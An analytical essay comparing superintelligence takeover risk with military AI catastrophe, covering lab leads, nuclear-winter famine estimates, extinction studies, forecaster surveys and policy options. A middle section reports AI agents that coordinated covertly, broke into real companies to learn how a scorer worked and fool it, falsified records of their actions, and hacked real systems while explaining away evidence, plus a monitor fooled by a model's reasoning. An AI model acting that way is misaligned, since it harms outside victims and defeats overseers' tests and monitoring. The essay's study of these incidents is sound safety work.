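Public rankings don't suggest that any one company is about to pull far ahead. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its main index. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Astra only three points behind Fable on that index and level with it on another.

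But a ranking covers only the models that companies let outsiders test. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two models were involved, and Klare describes the unreleased one as more powerful. Anthropic also has an internal research model, though it rates that model as roughly equal to its named model Claude Mythos 5. A company whose AI had become extremely good at AI research might well keep it for its own staff. Its lead could then grow without appearing in the rankings, so close rankings are weaker evidence against a runaway leader than they seem. OpenAI has proposed that AI labs publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, which would give outsiders some warning.

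It also matters whether the lead belongs to a country or to a single system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, assumes that the closed models of American firms have a large lead in capabilities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found a much smaller one. It put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese model, and the gap had stayed in single digits for a year. Whatever its size, a lead shared by several American companies could give the United States an advantage over China without giving any one system an advantage over the rest. The classic superintelligence route requires a gap between the best project and the second best, even if both are in the same country.

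### How long a lead has to last

A lead matters only if someone has time to use it. Suppose one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and that at a certain level AI makes research ten times as fast. The leader would do 30 months' worth of ordinary research in the three months before the rival reached that level. The rival would then speed up too, but it would still be three months behind, with those 30 months of research left to do. If AI only doubled the speed of research, which is closer to today's figures, the rival would have six months of ordinary research left to do.

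Either way, the leader has about three months to do something its rival can't undo. That is plenty of time for a cyberattack. In July, OpenAI's agents went from their first messages to a large attack on another company in about three days. But building an economy that runs without people would take longer than three months. Even in *AI 2027*, where a superintelligent system directs the work, robot factories take about a year to reach a million robots a month.

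A short lead is therefore most dangerous if the leader uses it to get further ahead, for instance by sabotaging the rival's research. But if the rival's government discovered the sabotage, it might launch the kind of pre-emptive attack that Turchin and Denkenberger described. The leader also has to keep its model secure, because a rival that steals a copy immediately eliminates most of the lead.

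The time needed also depends on the system's abilities. A system that could persuade the rival's leaders to stop, or invent a weapon they couldn't counter, might need only days. Nobody can rule that out from the performance of weaker models. But America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years without proving decisive, and the gaps between the leading AI companies look more like weeks or months. A decisive lead seems unlikely while AI less than doubles the speed of research. It would become much more plausible if the cost of experiments fell as fast as the AI improved.

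### When models broke into real companies

A runaway system poses this kind of danger only if it acts against its makers' wishes. Until the summer of 2026, most evidence about whether systems do this came from staged laboratory tests. The break-ins also happened during tests, but they had real victims.

The largest case began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

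Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of an oversight by the test's designers, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They had worked out the answers within hours, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had found them and fail any agent that had cheated. In their written reasoning, the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for passwords and computing infrastructure that the group could share. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included such a check.

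The agents were also well organised. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy". The agent that started the message board was running low on compute, so it passed its work to an agent with more, which then gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, to get information for the group. A few had scruples, including one that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

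Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did tamper with records of their own actions, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But these were small, easily noticed experiments, and the tampering was mostly aimed at fooling the scorer.

These conclusions about motive deserve some caution. Three people had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI to read most of them, and in one case the AI's account made a deceptive act sound innocent. They couldn't question the unreleased model responsible for about 95% of the activity. Their evidence covered only 7 to 13 July, but agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Readers of the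 LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation* also objected that OpenAI could redact the findings and decide whether to invite the investigators back. METR says no unmarked redactions affected its main conclusions.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic published a longer assessment of its own models in September. It had found four incidents in which versions of Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

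In July, Anthropic treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September it no longer found this convincing and identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that would have required it to stop. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

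The models differed a good deal:

- Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In replays it was much less likely to go ahead if it had clues that nobody had authorised this.
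- An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the target was real. This may have been luck, since it usually continued when researchers replayed the scenario.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of those models never had open access to the internet, so we can't infer from the search how often a model would use such access if it had it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 episode, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

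The failure of the safeguards is perhaps more worrying than the behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A method that depends on models explaining themselves honestly is weakest when a model believes its own faulty reasoning.

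### A weapon off course, or a system with its own interests?

Biddle compares the break-ins to a guided missile that veers off course after launch. Klare sees the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI will pursue its own interests. He describes superintelligent AI as "a mathematical construct with its own aspirations and preferences".

The evidence about goals favours Biddle's view. People told these systems to hack, and the systems hacked the wrong targets while trying to complete the exercise. Nobody found a model whose goal was power, freedom or revenge, and even OpenAI's agents, which went furthest, were trying to pass a test.

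But METR found that, unlike a missile heading for the wrong target, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. They also recruited help, shared resources and tried to hide what they had done. Biddle's comparison makes the problem sound like poor steering, which engineers could fix by aiming better. The agents were dangerous because they could find new routes to their goal, which was the ability OpenAI was testing.

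The incidents fit the theory of instrumental goals better than either comparison, since the July agents gathered resources and tried to evade checks just to pass a test. They also complicate Bostrom's exception for systems that care only about their present task. Some agents sacrificed their own runs, but the project continued because others were working towards the same goal. This is close to Bostrom's point that for software, preserving a goal can matter more than survival.

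None of this shows that a superintelligent system would try to take over the world. The agents' goals were narrow, some refused, and Anthropic's newer models misbehaved less often than Mythos 5. But it does make one part of the sceptics' case hard to defend, because capable systems do cause harm that their makers never intended, while apparently understanding that they shouldn't, and companies have released models without discovering this first.

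Hundreds of cooperating agents also fit neither of the scenarios the argument began with. They were not a single mind carrying out a secret plan, because no agent controlled all the others and at least one refused to join, and they were not a faulty weapon in an army's hands. We could call them one system, since most of the activity came from copies of one model, but their strength came more from numbers and organisation than from any copy's ability. As Cold Takes argued, a large group could be dangerous without any superintelligent member if it had enough computing power to run on. In July that computing power belonged mainly to OpenAI, which later deactivated the unreleased model and locked it away. This would have been much harder if working copies had been running on other people's machines.

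## How many people each route could kill, and whether humanity would recover

Blast and fire would probably kill less than a tenth of humanity, even in a large nuclear war. Whether the war reached the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe would therefore depend on later harvests, which are hard to predict. Drone swarms and attacks on power grids would be unlikely to kill that many people without starting a nuclear war. A takeover by a superintelligent system could leave people alive but unable to rebuild.

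### Famine after a nuclear war

According to the theory of *nuclear winter*, if enough city fires merge into firestorms, their heat carries soot into the stratosphere. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere is above the rain, so soot there can block sunlight for years. The ground cools and crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists modelled six wars. They put each war's soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather to calculate harvests and fish catches, and worked out how many people each country could feed. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. In the last, Russia fights the United States and its allies. The figures are for the population of 2010, about 6.7 billion.

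| Weapons used | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
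| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

Even the largest war directly kills less than 6% of the population, but when deaths from hunger are included, every war except the smallest kills more than 10%. In the largest, farmland is almost 15°C colder at the worst point, and crops provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war.

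These totals depend on what people do as well as on the weather. The model assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain that would have gone to animals. It also assumes that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. If the whole world instead shared its food equally, wasted none and ate all the animals' grain, there would be enough for everyone even after the war with 500 weapons, for which the estimate is otherwise 2.5 billion deaths. That outcome seems unlikely, because governments have banned food exports during much milder shortages. The model also leaves out greenhouses, seaweed and crops that tolerate cold, which could reduce the deaths, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could increase them.

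### How much soot?

The soot is the most disputed part of the calculation. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by Congress, found large uncertainties at every stage between an explosion and a failed harvest. Modern cities may not burn like the cities bombed in the 1940s. Nobody knows how well rubble burns, how high the smoke would rise, or how much of it rain would remove as it rose. These uncertainties accumulate, so the estimated death toll is less certain than any single step. The expert committee that conducted the review did no modelling of its own, so it offered no alternative death toll.

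The committee also thought some earlier studies had assumed too many warheads. Several assumed that countries would use their entire arsenals, but the committee considered about half more likely. Its own example of a large war involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in the table.

By a rough calculation, the death toll depends heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. If 2,000 warheads did damage in proportion to the 4,400, they would kill about 160 million people directly and produce 68 million tonnes of soot. Interpolating from the table, about 3 billion people would be left without food if all the soot reached the stratosphere, and about 1.9 billion if half did. If only a tenth did, the number would be under 400 million, and the war would kill about 8% of the population, including direct deaths. That would still be the worst disaster in history, but it would fall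 short of the 10% threshold.

Someone who doubts the soot estimates can therefore believe that nuclear war is quite likely but that a global catastrophe, defined this way, is not.

### From most people to everyone

Killing most people is much easier than killing everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, proposed a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* explains that a team of three hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. The team studied whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or the climate, not whether it would try.

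It found no way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places that would burn best, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Several pathogens together might kill nearly everyone they reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too.

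The clearest extinction threat the team identified was deliberate damage to the climate. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

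The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. The goal of causing extinction.
2. Control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or missile launchers.
3. The ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that none of the three methods would plausibly cause extinction unless somebody was deliberately trying to. This makes extinction by the military route look even less likely, because nobody in a war that starts from a false alarm is trying to kill everyone. The report accepts, as Turchin does, that several methods could work together. For example, a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where people had survived. But somebody would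 have to keep attacking survivors long after the war had lost any military purpose.

A superintelligence might not need extinction as a goal in order to cause it. RAND thinks nobody could release enough of the gases by accident, because they would have to hide the work from people who might stop it. A system that already controlled the world would have nobody to hide from, and it could ruin the climate to benefit its data centres, as Linch suggested.

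The fourth requirement is harder to avoid because, as Richards and colleagues pointed out, AI still depends on people for its electricity. If a system attempted a takeover before it could maintain itself, the result might resemble a war, with terrible losses but a chance for the survivors to rebuild.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could kill everyone else by any method and at any speed.

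The reply is right that taking control is easier than causing extinction, and that a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if most people lived. But the Dutch got their country back after five years because Germany's enemies were strong enough to defeat it. The argument therefore still depends on the AI having a decisive lead.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

RAND didn't estimate how likely any of this was. The most detailed attempt to quantify both dangers is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants spent months making predictions and trying to persuade each other. Some were specialists, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction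 as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The table gives the median answers. The AI figures come from a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute.

| Who and by when | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |
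| Specialists, by 2100 | 8% | 12% | 0.55% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their median forecasts imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with one AI catastrophe in six. For the period up to 2030, they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause either a catastrophe or extinction.

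AI ranks first on both measures by 2100 in the specialists' estimates. But 13 nuclear specialists gave the 8% estimate and 30 AI specialists gave the 12% estimate, so the difference may partly reflect who chooses to work in each field.

Neither pair of columns exactly matches a route. The nuclear figures include wars in which AI plays no part, so they overstate the nuclear danger from military AI. The AI figures aren't limited to superintelligence and could include a catastrophe that people cause with AI.

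Much of the disagreement about nuclear risk was over whether soot would cause a nuclear winter. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would. One team noted that most of the research seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control. The team couldn't tell whether the frightening results had led these researchers to campaign or their campaigning had influenced the results.

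The disagreement about AI was even wider. According to a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, individual estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

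### What has changed since

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the superforecasters did badly on those about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did.

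Across the whole tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions held much the same views about long-term risk as people who did badly, so it doesn't follow that the superforecasters also underestimated the danger. A better guide is a follow-up survey that asked them to assume faster progress. The superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament. On the assumption that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, they put it at 1%. Specialists went from 2% to 6%.

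Newer forecasts reverse the superforecasters' order for catastrophe, at least if AI advances quickly. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel about two possible futures, and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave a 2% chance that it would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. If by 2030 it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the median estimate was 10%, and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. That leaves only about 5% for causes that don't involve AI, though subtracting one median from another is unreliable.

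The survey gives no separate figures for extinction or nuclear war. It also doesn't separate the two routes, because some forecasters expected AI to be involved in almost any catastrophe. They might count a nuclear war that began with a false report from an AI system as an AI catastrophe.

People who work on AI tend to give higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave a median answer of 25% to a similar question. Before the Harvard event in the paper's title, the audience's median was between 40% and 60%. These last two groups largely selected themselves, since people who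 think the danger is negligible are unlikely to work in AI safety or attend such an event.

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are the ones that most strongly support the superintelligence side. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the following century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, a ratio of 100 to one. The superforecasters' ratio for extinction was about five to one. Part of the gap arises because Ord also counts outcomes in which an AI takes permanent control but leaves people alive.

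### A calculation with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how one route can be more likely to cause a catastrophe while the other is the greater existential risk. In the last row, a military catastrophe kills 2 billion people. A catastrophic takeover kills all 8 billion in the half of cases where humanity does not recover, and 2 billion in the other half.

| | Military route | Superintelligence route |
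|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of those catastrophes with no recovery | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe | 0.02% | 0.25% |
| Expected deaths | 40 million | 25 million |

The superintelligence route poses 12.5 times as much existential risk as the military route, but the military route is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The military route also has more expected deaths (40 million, compared with 25 million), which will matter most to readers who care mainly about people alive today.

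The two routes would pose equal existential risk if the chance of a catastrophic takeover were 0.04% instead of 0.5%, or if humanity failed to recover from 12.5% of military catastrophes instead of 1%.

Suppose that military rivalry makes developers less careful, raising the chance of a catastrophic takeover from 0.5% to 0.7%. If humanity never recovers from half of such takeovers, rivalry adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, five times the 0.02 percentage points that the military route contributes directly. With these numbers, the arms race threatens humanity's long-term future far more by making superintelligence dangerous than through any wars it might start.

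### How far to trust such numbers

Forecasters' actual estimates vary so much that they can support either ranking. A forecaster who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at one in a million, and thinks a lasting takeover without extinction is equally unlikely, could easily rank the military route first on every measure. One who puts the chance of extinction at 37% would almost certainly rank the superintelligent system first.

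*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review that found no good data on long-range forecasters, so nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting the next year are also good at predicting the next century. Axios says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Another difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that people infer future dangers from past ones and so leave out whatever they haven't imagined. As a partial remedy, they point to a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. The instructions specify the street corner in Atlanta, the amount of explosive, the radioactive material and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write equally detailed AI disasters and a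 separate group of insurance specialists to estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

This would probably help more with military AI than with superintelligence, because there is no record of how a superintelligent system behaves. An insurer asked about a cyberattack on a power grid can at least look up how long transformers take to replace.

We can't really do without numbers either. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger points out that decision-makers rely on forecasts even if they never state them. A government that spends far more on one danger than another, for example, has made a judgment about both.

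The comparisons may be more trustworthy than the absolute figures. Superforecasters and specialists disagreed by a factor of eight about the chance of AI extinction, but both groups' medians imply that an AI catastrophe is several times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. The specialists' medians imply that about one in four AI catastrophes would do so, compared with about one in 15 nuclear catastrophes. This agreement between the groups supports the least intuitive part of the example, though it doesn't prove it, since both groups had read many of the same arguments.

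### Would the survivors rebuild?

The example assumed that humanity would recover from 99 out of 100 military catastrophes. The best reason to believe this is the number of survivors. Even the largest war in the famine model leaves about a billion people alive, roughly as many as in 1800. They would have books, tools and plenty of refined metal in the ruins, and would know that vaccines and electricity are possible. The worst of the cold would pass within a few years, and most of it within about a decade. Australia and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, though they would probably have to cope with many refugees.

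Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people, and that is some reason for optimism. But the plague left fields and buildings intact and didn't ruin the harvest for years in a row.

Humanity could also survive a catastrophe but never recover. RAND warns in its report that a smaller, poorer humanity would be far more vulnerable to the next one. Suppose that rebuilding takes 300 years, and that each century has a 1% chance of a second disaster that ends the recovery for good. The chance of failure is then 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, three times the figure in the example. At 5% per century, it is about 14%, which would be enough to make the military route the larger existential risk in the example.

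The second disaster could be another nuclear war. If countries used about half of their arsenals in the first one, as the National Academies committee thinks likely, the rest would remain, possibly controlled by governments desperate for food. Rebuilding could also take longer than building did the first time, because earlier generations have burned much of the easily reached coal and oil.

The assumption that humanity would fail to recover from half of all catastrophic takeovers is no more certain. Recovery depends mostly on whether the system still needs people. If it does, the survivors might be able to bargain with it or cut off its electricity, so half may be too high. If it can run and repair everything itself, the survivors would have to defeat a system that had already beaten a much larger and richer humanity, so half is probably too low.

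## What each view implies for priorities

Governments and donors have to act before anyone settles which route is more likely. Their first priorities should depend heavily on which view they hold, and some measures that would reduce one danger would worsen the other.

### If the main danger is superintelligence

People who fear a misaligned superintelligence want more alignment research, limits on computing power, and a pause or ban on AI that improves itself.

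Alignment researchers look for training methods that give a system the goals its makers intended, and for tests that show when training has failed. The tests need work, since Anthropic's pre-release checks missed how reckless its models could be. But a system that improved itself quickly might not leave time for this research, so many of these researchers also want to slow AI companies down.

Limits on computing power appeal to people who worry most about a single superintelligent system, because training a leading model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which governments can count. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A standard 2024 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so reaching that threshold takes roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Inspectors could find a building with that many chips from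 its electricity use alone.

A fixed limit gets weaker every year, though. Suppose better methods halve the calculations needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a model with that ability takes about 3,600 chips, and after six years about 450. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it affected ordinary businesses. The limit fails soonest in the case that worries people most, where AI is doing the research and the methods improve faster.

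A ban on developing superintelligence would be hard to define. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for such a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. But companies already use AI to speed up AI research, and no obvious line separates a helpful coding agent from the start of recursive self-improvement. A workable ban would need inspectors with access to the companies' records and a measurable trigger, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided.

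### If the main danger is military use

The military view calls for more separate measures, because a rule that keeps a drone from choosing its own targets does not protect against a false intelligence report.

For decision-support systems, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs, stricter approval for riskier uses, and tests of how people behave when using the software. An audit log might have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship much earlier.

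Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, focuses on nuclear weapons. He thinks the principle of keeping a human in the loop is necessary but too vague, since governments haven't agreed what it means or how to enforce it. He wants the nuclear powers to commit formally to human control, report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and accept independent audits. He also wants them to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to check whether a warning is real.

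He also proposes an automated "firebreak" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. For example, a fleet's automatic defences might respond to an attack three times, then wait for an officer to authorise more. That would interrupt an exchange in which each machine hits back harder than the last. But an enemy who knew the limit could plan a fourth attack, so navies would probably accept firebreaks only if their rivals did too.

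In AI Frontiers, Singer dismisses efforts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as symbolic. He instead recommends limits on manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles, better education about AI for political and military leaders, and stronger defences so that countries gain less from arms races. He and Kimball disagree less than this suggests. Governments would give up very little by promising never to delegate a launch decision to AI, but it would be a poor result if negotiators spent years on that promise and never reached the harder question of what information AI may provide to a president.

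Founders Pledge also advises against prioritising a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons. It prefers *confidence-building measures*, modest steps that make rivals' behaviour easier to predict. For example, in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships operating near each other, because collisions and mock attacks were becoming dangerous. A modern version could set minimum distances for unmanned boats, or require each side to announce tests of autonomous systems in advance.

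Resilience matters if all this fails. Spare transformers and manual controls would shorten a blackout after a cyberattack, and food stocks would save lives after a nuclear war.

### If the two are connected

People who think rivalry drives both dangers would begin with agreements between the rivals. The United States and China would then have less reason to rush an untested system into service or to fear a surprise attack. An agreement would need inspections, because a government that suspected the other of cheating would start rushing again.

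*Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes choosing policies that make sense whether AI remains a powerful but manageable technology or becomes an autonomous power. It also proposes considering whether the evidence that would settle a question will arrive in time to change course. This second test is a good one for a pause, since proof that a system can escape control might come only when it has escaped. The first test, however, favours measures that nobody much objects to, such as more expertise in government. A long pause would give up large benefits if AI turned out to be manageable, so it would probably fail that test even if it were the only measure that worked.

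The measures compare roughly as follows:

| Measure | Against a superintelligent takeover | Against a military catastrophe | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified agreements between the US and China | Helps, by reducing the rush | Helps, by reducing fear and surprise | Each side may suspect cheating |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Helps if a system escapes | Helps if a victim suspects a foreign attack | A false message could mislead |
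| Alignment research | Helps | Helps a little, by making advice more reliable | Perfect obedience also suits a dictator |
| Limits on computing power or a ban on self-improvement | Helps | Helps only if rivals consent | Enforcing it by force could start a war |
| Testing and labelling of decision-support systems | Little effect | Helps | Slows armies that fear falling behind |
| Longer decision time for nuclear weapons | Little effect | Helps | Little |
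| Limits on autonomous weapons | May delay a takeover | Helps, mostly at lower death tolls | Leaves civilian laboratories untouched |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Helps until the system can evade them | Helps if a weapon malfunctions | An enemy might trigger them |
| Resilient power and food supplies | Helps only if people can still recover | Helps | Little |
| A national race to build safe superintelligence first | Helps only if the winner is careful | Harmful | Gives rivals a reason to attack |

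People who otherwise agree disagree about the last row. Some who fear superintelligence think a careful country should build it before a reckless one does. Suppose this race lowers the chance of a takeover from 10% to 8%, but raises the chance of nuclear war from 5% to 15% because the losing side grows desperate. Using the earlier assumption that a takeover kills five billion people on average and a war kills two billion, the race prevents 100 million expected deaths and causes 200 million. But if half of takeovers and only one in 100 wars are permanent catastrophes, the race removes one percentage point of existential risk and adds 0.1. On these numbers, someone who wants to minimize expected deaths should oppose the race, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival should support it. In practice, racing also tempts developers to skimp on safety, so it may not lower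 the chance of a takeover at all.

Enforcing a ban can create the same conflict. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. His position follows if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, because a nuclear war probably would not. For anyone who puts the chance of a takeover at 1%, this policy is terrible. A ban negotiated by both sides would be much less dangerous, which is one reason to seek agreements first.

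### Does talk of superintelligence distract from war?

Biddle, Lennard, and Gebru and Bender all complain that dramatic stories about superintelligence draw attention away from what AI is doing now. Swoboda and colleagues set out the general complaint as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
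2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. Executives in other industries have long influenced policy, and tobacco companies used their influence to play down risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. The second premise is also doubtful, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They accept that there could be some trade-offs, such as whether to spend effort on removing bias from training data.

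In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three survey experiments with 10,800 people to test how headlines about catastrophic AI risk affect public opinion. Some participants read these headlines, while others read about AI's immediate effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

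This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one thing. It is weaker evidence about military AI, because the critics' complaint is partly about specialists, journalists and officials, whose time is limited. If a defence committee holds only one hearing on AI and uses it all to discuss extinction, it has no time left to discuss chatbots in intelligence work. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to study hearings, staff and budgets rather than opinion polls.

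Diplomacy between the United States and China suggests that work on each risk can help with the other. Governments set up talks under the name of superintelligence, and American officials have used them to raise the issue of human control over military decisions. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue more generally that fear of extreme outcomes creates support for arms control, as it did before the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. But they are writing about military AI, and call the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity a fantasy. Fear also doesn't always produce restraint, since it led the superpowers to build tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

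Swoboda and colleagues mention a more serious charge, from a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, that stories of all-powerful AI encourage countries to race to build it. They found no evidence that the stories caused the investment in AI, but the charge is plausible for stories in which the first country to build superintelligence dominates the world forever, since these give governments a reason to hurry. Campaigners who use such stories to get officials' attention may therefore be increasing the military danger. Those who warn instead that whoever builds superintelligence will die may be reducing that danger, because they give governments a reason to stop.

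A related argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, would make most work on superintelligence unnecessary. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people design it carelessly, trust it too much or regulate it badly, and we already have good reasons to correct those failings, so we needn't spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. But people have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter. Training officers to question a chatbot wouldn't help an engineer notice that a model behaves well only during tests. And if every possible disaster counts as human frailty, the argument is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to fund.

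### Where the money goes

Singer complains of a different kind of distraction, in the funding of military AI research. In AI Frontiers he lists ten funders of research on AI and nuclear war, including the Pentagon, Anthropic and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. He says they have spent millions of dollars on studies of AI deciding whether to start a nuclear war, a scenario familiar from films, while neglecting arms races, miscalculation and speed.

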